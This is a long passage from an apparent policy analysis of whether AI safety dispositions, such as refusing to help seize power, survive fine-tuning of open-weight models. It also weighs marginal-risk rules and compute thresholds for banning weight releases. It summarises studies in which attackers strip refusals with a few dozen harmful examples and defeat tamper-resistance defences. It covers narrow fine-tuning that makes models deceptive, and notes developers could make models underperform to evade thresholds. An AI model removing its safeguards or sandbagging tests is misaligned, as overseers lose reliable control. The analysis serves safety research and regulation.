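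Qi and colleagues did not retest TAR's results for refusals, partly because the original TAR paper had reported only a marginal benefit. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) later found that simple attacks could defeat both TAR and SEAM, a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences against fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

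*TamperBench* is the broadest test so far. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models had defences against tampering built by other researchers. For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 while the model kept its abilities. The TAR defence reduced the worst harm score by 0.12, but few developers would accept the loss of ability that came with it. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one.

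Most of these models had at most 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), far fewer than today's leading open-weight models. Greater size does not seem to help, though. In a preliminary test, Hossain and colleagues raised the harm score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 with 64 examples. At least one developer, Thinking Machines, has drawn the same conclusion about its own models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before it released the weights, and argues that refusals cannot be a durable safeguard for an open-weight model.

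Safety training survives better when fine-tuning is not malicious or the attack is weaker. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data, its harm score averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. They also tested a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Booster helped little against the full attack. On present evidence, refusals do not survive a deliberate attempt to remove them, but they may partly survive a company's fine-tuning for ordinary purposes, and better defences could help in that case.

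### Leaving knowledge out

Developers can also try to make a model safe by ensuring that it never learns dangerous information. An attacker then has to train the model on that information, which takes more work than getting it to output information it already has.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded every training document that contained two or more terms associated with biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

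They then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge that had been filtered out. The models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, the test that TAR had failed, did not restore the knowledge either.

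Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and Casper and colleagues suggest that overcoming resistance to thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the right data would be harder. The weapons-related test questions and texts they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and those were fairly harmless substitutes. Someone who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous biology might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, but nobody has measured how good the data would have to be.

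A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned. The filtered models answered the questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the relevant passage. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked this use of supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note, however, that an attacker who can find the passage with a search tool could also read it without the model's help.

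Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss and seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. O'Brien and colleagues caution that their tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument because it yields one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wanted to offer virology abilities to a vetted laboratory and withhold them from everyone else would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get both versions from one training run, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

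GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive field. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology modules always learn from them, while the shared core learns from only some of them. When it trains on general text, the core learns and the modules mostly stay inactive. Knowledge of virology therefore tends to collect in the virology modules. Deleting them leaves a model that behaves roughly as if the developer had filtered virology out of the training data. The developer could keep the full model on its own servers and release the weights of a copy without the sensitive modules.

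The researchers measure what remains with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (baseline training needed to match the altered model) ÷ (the baseline's full training)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means the altered model predicts virology text about as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training. An ideal method would score 1 on the fields it keeps and 0 on those it removes. In practice, the score on removed fields stays well above 0 because of the model's general language ability.

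In tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, GRAM did nearly as well as filtering on both counts, and the removed fields were about as hard to restore. It also produced the five versions with a fifth of the training compute that filtering needed. When the developer had labelled only half the data, GRAM worked better than filtering, with an average ratio of 0.60 on removed fields against 0.85. Both methods worked better on larger models, up to the largest size tested, 5 billion parameters.

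These results come from tests against a much weaker attacker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the model's knowledge of each field with about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of that knowledge. They have not tested models as large as those leading developers release, and they do not know how well the separation holds up under the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In an Alignment Forum summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, they describe the work as preliminary and note that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. Anthropic nevertheless cited the research in its July statement as a promising way to make open weights safer.

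### Why missing knowledge is a poor model for a disposition

Both methods work by making an attacker supply what the model lacks. If a model has never learned a laboratory protocol, the attacker has to provide it in training data or a prompt. But a model that refuses to help with a coup already has the abilities the coup would need, so the attacker only has to remove its refusals. In the experiments, 64 examples were enough to break down the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model, while 300 million tokens were not enough to teach a much smaller model the biology it lacked.

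O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities. Precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can find and remove most of those documents. A propensity, such as attempting to comply with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge. They examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful content filtered out, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The hypothesis fits the evidence so far.

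Filtering out whatever might help someone seize power would also remove useful knowledge about ministries and armies. It might also make the model worse at refusing, since a model without information about coups may fail to identify requests that would help with one. Some researchers suspect that models need information about bad behaviour to avoid it, and in some tests the other team's filtered models were easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones.

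Modules don't solve this problem. In the main GRAM experiment, the text for each sensitive field was only about 0.25% as large as the general text. Virology papers are also fairly easy to tell apart from other documents, but the administrative work of a coup is not a separate field. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with useful ones. A developer could perhaps remove a specialised skill that a coup might use, such as hacking, but even this overlaps with defending computer systems.

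### Tests of dispositions that protect human control

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a model's refusal to help people seize power survives fine-tuning. The studies above mostly measured either refusals of harmful requests or knowledge about weapons. A few others come closer to testing this, but their results support different conclusions.

The most encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model to show fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to human correction and the protection of human agency. Examples of these traits made up 5% of the data in the training stage they studied. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and benefit. The researchers then fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or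 unsafe medical advice. Afterwards, the model with the extra training still scored higher on the alignment evaluations, and its scores had declined less.

This suggests that a broad disposition can be harder to remove by accident. It does not show that the disposition would withstand an attack, because the fine-tuning targeted medical advice and nobody was trying to remove the model's respect for human control. The researchers say only that the training may partially reduce the damage, and that they have not yet isolated the cause.

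Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to instil good behaviour during pretraining. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems act well when the stakes are high. They then trained every model as an assistant in the same way, first on more than 2 million conversations and then on preferred and rejected answers. Finally, they tested the models on scenarios involving matters such as deception and power-seeking, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Under a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained with the extra documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without them.

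So a disposition from early training can outlast much later training. But part of that later training was meant to make the models safer, whereas an attacker would train them to be less safe. The questions also concerned whether an AI system would act badly on its own account, and a model that declines to seize power for itself could still draft the orders for a general who intends to.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies a side effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model deceptive or hostile on unrelated subjects. In one example, a model had learned the task by step 8 and was still aligned, but it was misaligned after 40 steps. A business that fine-tunes a model could therefore remove a broad safety disposition without noticing, though careful training might prevent this.

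These studies tested refusals of other requests, so a legislature has to infer from them that fine-tuning would also remove a model's refusal to help with a coup. The inference is strong for deliberate attacks, because that refusal is the same kind of trained tendency and the model has all the abilities it needs to help once the refusal is gone. The inference is much weaker for ordinary fine-tuning, where the refusal may be only partly lost and the OpenAI results give some reason for hope.

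A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could write requests for help taking power unlawfully and pair each with a similar but lawful request, such as drafting emergency orders that a parliament has approved. They would measure how the model responds, fine-tune one copy on ordinary business data and another to try to remove the refusals, and then test both copies in the same way. The test should include long tasks as well as single questions, since a coup would require sustained work. This would cost far less than training the model. A government could reasonably be expected to pay for the experiment before restricting open weights because of this disposition.

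### Closed models are vulnerable too

The 2023 experiment worked on both an open and a closed model, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting the distribution of weights does not fix the underlying weakness. Attackers can also jailbreak a closed model by finding a prompt that gets it to answer despite its safety training.

As with MacCarthy's version of this objection, the answer depends on what the company can still do after an attack has worked.

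| | Jailbreak of a closed model | Fine-tuning on a company's service | Fine-tuning of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The prompt | A copy on the company's servers | A copy on the attacker's machine |
| What the company can observe | Requests and answers | The training data, and later requests and answers | Nothing, unless the attacker publishes the result |
| What it can do once it finds out | Improve the model or its filters for every user | Disable the altered copy and close the account | Publish a safer version, which the attacker can ignore |

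A company can change its closed model to block a jailbreak, while an altered copy of an open-weight model on someone's own machine will work indefinitely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. It adds that attackers may be able to study open weights to find flaws in similar closed models, so open models may account for some of the weakness of closed ones.

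Thinking Machines says that customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can do more damage than they could with prompts alone, but less than with a downloaded copy of the model. The company sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The technical difference is still real, provided that the company monitors its customers and acts on what it finds.

Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that get past a company's checks by mixing a small amount of harmful material with harmless data or otherwise disguising it. If a government banned open weights but let companies offer unmonitored fine-tuning, customers could rent an altered model instead of downloading one. A ban would therefore need to require these companies to check whether fine-tuned copies still have the mandated disposition. None of these controls restrains the developer, which can retrain its own model whenever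 it likes, so keeping the weights closed does not protect the disposition if the people planning a coup control the developer.

### Who has to show what

One successful attack within the stated budget is enough to show that a safety disposition does not survive fine-tuning. Showing that it does survive requires very different evidence, because a failed attack shows at most that one particular attack doesn't work.

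Suppose testers run an attack five times and it fails each time. An attack with a 45% chance of success per run would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.55^5 is roughly 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, five failures therefore cannot rule out an attack that works nearly half the time. Someone who ran such an attack ten times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Even 28 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of about 10%. These calculations apply only to repeats of the same attack, not to methods the testers have not tried.

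Tse and colleagues want worst-case testing to cover fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights, compression, merging with other models and distillation. They report that current safeguards typically fail across these methods. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which attacks testers need to try and which are redundant.

The law therefore has to say who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would place it on the developer and allow open release only when credible evidence shows that the risks can be effectively mitigated. Anthropic's statement leaves the decision to tests but does not specify whether a model may be released if they are inconclusive.

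Whether the government or the developer bears the burden of proof makes little difference at present for refusals of dangerous requests. The government would need only one demonstration that people can remove them, and researchers have produced many, while no known method would let a developer show that they are durable. The choice matters much more for a refusal to help with a coup, since nobody has directly tested whether it survives fine-tuning, and for any new safeguard that seems to work. In those cases, uncertainty blocks the release if the developer bears the burden. Otherwise the release goes ahead, and nobody can reverse it if the safeguard later fails.

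A sensible rule might split the burden of proof. The government would have to show that the specific disposition it has mandated can be removed from similar models by an attacker within the stated budget. To do so, it would have to run the missing experiment. A developer could then seek an exemption by showing that its own model is different, under the following conditions.

- The regulator sets the attacker's budget in advance, so that the developer cannot choose a weak opponent.
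- Independent testers get the weights themselves and enough time to adapt their attacks to the safeguard.
- They repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result, as well as the average.
- They check that the safeguard has not ruined the model's ordinary abilities, and that the altered model is still capable enough to matter.

Developers are unlikely to produce this evidence unless they are required to. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models after removing the safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release, though Thinking Machines has since done the same for Inkling.

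Even a model that met all these conditions would have withstood only the attacks known at the time. A regulator can require a closed model to pass again each year as attacks improve, but it can't reverse the publication of weights. The attacker's budget assumed in the test should therefore allow for some years of progress, which makes an exemption harder to get.

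## Measuring what one more release adds to the risk

Publishing a dangerous model adds little risk if attackers can already download one that is just as useful to them, or find the same help on the internet. In that case, blocking the release protects nobody. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed this objection into a method for assessing marginal risk. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, but opponents of open release can use the method too.

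### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues argue that anyone making a case against open weights should work through six steps separately for each kind of misuse. In one of their examples, attackers use AI to find flaws in software.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers have long had free tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
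3. Describe the existing defences. Companies search their own software, protect it in layers and pay outsiders who report problems.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models in this way.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
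6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. In this case, defenders must continue to have the better tools and must pay to use them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk here. For fake sexual images of real people, they followed the same steps and reached the opposite conclusion. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and there were already victims. But a large added risk justifies a ban only if the ban can reduce it, and Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop such small models from spreading. They preferred action against the specially altered versions and the images themselves.

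Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Four offered no evidence of added risk, including the 2023 paper in which Seger and colleagues argued for withholding some models' weights. Kapoor and colleagues judged these studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. They also cited two studies which found that language models did not give people significantly better access to the information needed to make bioweapons than the internet did.

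The method has held up better than these findings. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, also a closed model, had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Leading open models are only months behind in cyber capabilities, according to a British estimate that Hedlin cites. A repeat of the 2024 analysis of software flaws would therefore need to reconsider whether defenders still have the better tools.

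Researchers have also begun to quantify some of the steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small business, first without AI and then with every attacker making full use of it. The difference is an estimate of the risk that AI as a whole adds. A decision about one release requires comparing the risk with the new model to the risk with only the models already available. Two developers have attempted this narrower comparison.

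### Two releases judged by what they would add

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst-case risk of releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing power who could alter gpt-oss but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

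The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version in biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data. The data included laboratory protocols in which the model had to find errors that another model had inserted. They trained another version on 264 hacking puzzles.

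The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on the other tests. It was generally the strongest open model, but mostly by small margins. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly beat DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and led clearly only on a new troubleshooting test. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek. In cybersecurity, it did worse than o3, and none of the models tested could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

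Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what attackers could do in biology, and OpenAI released it. They had altered only their own model, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead over other open models. But they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They measured test scores, and nobody knows how many points on a biology test correspond to a given increase in the chance of an attack.

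Models can also be highly dangerous when the gap between them is small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models on the laboratory-knowledge test scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology startup that retrained the model heavily for its own purposes and then published the result. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for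 "High" biological capability in advance, but did not share them.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach relies on a baseline that keeps changing and has no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

Thinking Machines used similar reasoning for Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly assessed whether they would add materially to the risk from existing open models. It also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because the models could handle images and audio or were easy to customise and run.

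The company tested the models itself and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. FAR.AI, for example, tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran weapons and cyber tests on versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models.

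This conclusion is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it as easily as OpenAI's. Inkling scores below GLM-5.2, an open model, on every reasoning and coding test in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). However, the card has no scores for the versions trained to comply. The company describes training the model to stop refusing requests, but does not mention the additional training in biology and hacking that OpenAI tried, so a serious attacker might get more harmful help from the model than its testers did.

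A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if it is cheap enough for many more people to run. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed version of Inkling-Small can run on a single high-end chip, while the larger Inkling needs at least four. Thinking Machines considered this possibility and decided that neither model meaningfully broadened access to dangerous capabilities.

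Neither company reported testing how much its model would help someone seize power. The results might not support a ban, since people can already download models that could do most of the administrative work of a coup. Another release would add to the risk only if the model could do something those models can't, such as run a ministry's paperwork for weeks with little supervision. A legislature that wants to block a model for this reason should compare it with the best open models on such long tasks, with refusals removed from all of them.

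### How small increases add up

A rule could permit any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than 3 percentage points over what existing models allow. If the chance starts at 5% and ten successive releases each add 2 points, all ten pass and the chance rises to 25%. The same rule would have blocked a single release that added those 20 points.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that regulators or companies must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning in their gpt-oss paper. Developers could also exploit the rule deliberately. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company can reduce the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps. An improvement worth 6 points could pass as three releases worth 2 points each.

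The total reaches 20 points only if each release gives attackers something new. If ten developers publish equally capable models, the first might add 2 points and the others almost nothing. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, argue that this requires attackers to know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more useful in combination. They were writing about companies that might weaken their safeguards because a competitor had weaker ones, but the same conditions apply to publishing weights. Ten similar releases would therefore probably add more than 2 points, though far fewer than 20.

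One solution is to compare every model with a fixed baseline, the world as it was on a set date. If the law allowed a total increase of 10 points over the original 5%, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would fail. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing each open release only with earlier ones. However, if someone publishes the sixth model anyway, a fixed baseline will keep blocking equivalent models even though they now add little risk.

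A regulator could instead limit the total increase over a given period, for example to 6 points a year. Three of the releases could go ahead each year, and the rest would have to wait. This would slow the increase without stopping it, so it makes sense only if defences improve in the meantime. It would also encourage developers to publish early, before their competitors used up the year's allowance.

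The regulator could also add a released model to the baseline only after defenders have adapted to it. Suppose they need six months to adapt to each release, after which it no longer helps attackers. The first release adds 2 points and passes. A second release a month later would put attackers 4 points above the level that defenders can handle, so it would have to wait.

This approach is the most closely tied to actual harm. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that whether a model's risk is acceptable depends on how resilient society is when the model is released. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that policymakers focus too much on safeguards inside models and too little on other defences, such as fixing software and controlling the ingredients of weapons, and this approach would take that concern into account. If those defences improve quickly,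 the rule would delay few releases. In biology, where Anthropic expects defence to take years even in the best case, the rule could delay a dangerous model for that long.

Deciding when defenders have adapted is difficult. A regulator would need measures such as the share of hospitals that have installed a security update, or the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders. Until it has these measures, a fixed baseline is easier to administer. The law should specify a baseline either way, because *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent ones.

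### A rule for deciding

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. A simple rule can do this:

bar the release if p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability of harm that the release adds, H is the size of that harm, s is the share of it that the ban would prevent, and C is the cost of the ban. All four should cover the same period. The left-hand side is the expected harm that the ban would prevent.

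Suppose publishing a model adds a 0.1% chance over the next year of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. Suppose also that a ban would prevent half of that added risk and cost $300 million. The ban's expected benefit is 0.001 × $1 trillion × 0.5, or $500 million, which exceeds its cost, so the ban is justified. The table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

| Case | p | H | s | Harm prevented | C | Result |
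|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 50% | $500 million | $300 million | Bar |
| Attack less likely | 0.05% | $1 trillion | 50% | $250 million | $300 million | Publish |
| Smaller attack | 0.1% | $100 billion | 50% | $50 million | $300 million | Publish |
| Ban easier to get around | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 20% | $200 million | $300 million | Publish |
| Ban more costly | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 50% | $500 million | $1 billion | Publish |

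Any of the four inputs can reverse the decision. The share prevented is easy to forget because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. In this example, the ban isn't worthwhile if the share is below 30%. The main reason it might be low is that the risks persist if other countries don't restrict comparable models, as NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* noted.

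The added probability is the hardest number to estimate. The ban is justified above 0.06% and unjustified below it, and no existing test of a model can distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%. Experts' estimates will also differ by much more than that. Suppose nine out of ten advisers put the added probability at 0.01% and the tenth puts it at 1%. If the government trusts them equally, it should use the average, about 0.11%, and bar the release. It would allow the release if it used the majority's figure, so the case for the ban depends almost entirely on the tenth adviser's estimate.

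Averaging advisers' estimates of the added risk is right in principle, since a small chance of being badly wrong matters when the harm is large. But it gives an adviser with an alarming estimate a lot of influence. The government should therefore ask that adviser to explain specifically how the attack would work and which step the new model makes easier, then test that step.

The added probability should be the net effect of a release, including the help it gives to defenders, which is easy to overlook. The net effect could be negative if a model helps hospitals repair their software more than it helps criminals attack it. Existing models are also easy to count twice. If p already measures only what the new model adds to them, s should be reduced only for ways around the ban, such as theft of the weights, a jailbreak of the closed version or a later release elsewhere.

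### The value of waiting

The rule above compares publishing a model with banning it for good, but a government can also delay the release and decide later. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, so waiting keeps both choices available.

Suppose publishing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, publication would cause $5 billion in expected harm that a ban would have prevented, and otherwise it would cause none. Publishing now is worth $1 billion minus 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million on average. A permanent ban is worth $0, so publication is the better choice under the rule.

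Now suppose six months of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $800 million. The government would then publish the model only if it proved safe, which is 90% likely. Waiting is worth 0.9 × $800 million, or $720 million, which is more than either publishing now or a permanent ban.

The value of waiting depends on how much the tests reveal. If they caught only half of dangerous models and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth $510 million, barely more than publishing at once. If they revealed nothing and the government published anyway, waiting would be worth $300 million. A delay is useful only if the test is good or defenders use the time to prepare.

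Delaying a model's public release can sometimes give defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could strengthen their defences before the public got the model. The company also notes that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes.

By the time a government ends a delay, a startup that needed the model may have closed, and customers may have chosen a foreign model. Officials may also keep extending a delay because they would be blamed for an attack but not for a product that nobody built. An order to delay a release should therefore specify what the government expects to learn and expire on a fixed date unless the government produces new evidence.

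### When no single release has a measurable effect

This method is poorly suited to gradual loss of human control, because no single release would have a measurable effect on it. If each release raised the share of society's AI work done by altered copies by 0.1 percentage points, every one would pass a limit of 3 points per release, even though a hundred releases would raise the share by 10 points.

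Measuring added risk also requires a baseline. Attackers made weapons and broke into computers before modern AI, so researchers can estimate how often they would succeed without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis. Apollo Research tested Inkling for scheming and sabotage, but those tests concern what one AI system might do and reveal little about what happens when a country's institutions come to depend on many such systems.

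The argument that people could use an existing model instead is weaker for risks from the way AI reshapes institutions. Someone planning an attack may need only one suitable model, so a second may add nothing to that risk. But Williams and colleagues point out that institutional risks may grow with each additional deployment. Still, a new open model sometimes replaces another open model that a business had already altered, and then the share of work done by altered copies stays the same.

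Regulators face a similar problem with air pollution. No single car has a measurable effect on a city's air, so they set standards for all cars and judge the result by total pollution. A legislature could likewise apply the decision rule to a ban as a whole, comparing ten years of open releases above some threshold with ten years without them. It would then also have to count the ban's downsides over all ten years and for every blocked model.

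This makes the comparison coherent but doesn't supply the numbers. The harm would be so large that even a tiny change in its probability could outweigh any plausible drawback of a ban. But a ban could change that probability in either direction. It might reduce the number of altered copies in use, but it might also leave governments and businesses dependent on a few companies with closed models. If the first effect lowered the chance of losing control by 0.1 percentage points and the second raised it by 0.2, the ban would make matters worse even if it had no other drawbacks.

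Tse and colleagues say they will add loss-of-control and systemic risks to their framework if evidence shows that open release makes those risks worse. A government could start collecting that evidence now by surveying and testing the models that banks, ministries and other large organisations use. Advocates of a ban on these grounds would also need to show that the organisations would switch to models that have the disposition, and that switching would leave people with more control.

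## Choosing the threshold

A regulator cannot estimate the expected harm of every new model before its developer publishes the weights. A release ban therefore needs a threshold that developers and officials can apply quickly. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a capability threshold is based on what the model can do in tests.

California's transparency law for AI developers offers some criteria for comparing possible thresholds. The law applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and officials must consider every year whether to recommend a different definition. According to the California Department of Technology, they have to take into account how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers its model, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold for a ban also has to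 keep tracking the danger as technology changes, and most of the candidates fail to do this.

| Threshold | What it measures | Who can check it | How developers could evade it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Effort spent on training | The developer; outsiders can only estimate | Distil a larger model, or rely on computation at run time | Badly, because the same ability takes less compute each year |
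| Parameter count | Size of the model | Anyone with the weights | Train a smaller model for longer | Badly, for the same reason |
| Benchmark score | Ability at set tasks | Anyone with access to the model | Make the model underperform | Badly, because models soon pass any fixed score |
| Tests of dangerous capability | Help with particular harms | Skilled testers with the weights | Suppress an ability that others can restore | Fairly well, if testers keep improving their methods |
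| Rank among current models | Position relative to rivals | Anyone, for public models | Wait for rivals to advance | Never expires, but loses its connection with danger |
| Distance above the best open model | Roughly what the release adds | Testers with access to both models | Publish in small steps | Rises with every open release |

### Training compute

Lawmakers have favoured compute thresholds because a developer plans its computing budget before training begins. SB 1047 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both used 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, as the compliance company Secure Privacy notes in a comparison with California's law. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also proposed 10^25, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These financial tests suit a law about audits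 and reports, which small firms would struggle to afford, but not a release ban, because dangerous weights are just as dangerous when a small company publishes them.

Outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters used for each token, then by the number of tokens of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25. But developers often keep the number of tokens secret, and the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high.

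A bigger problem is that training methods keep improving, so developers can reach the same ability with less compute each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate with this equation:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks, and F is the number of operations used to train it. The value of k determines how much capability extra compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family shared the same methods, so differences in compute could explain differences in capability. The average k was about 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

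At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The compute required will fall below the EU's 10^25 line in about 15 months. A developer with a model just over the limit could wait a few months, train an equally capable one with better methods, and release its weights legally.

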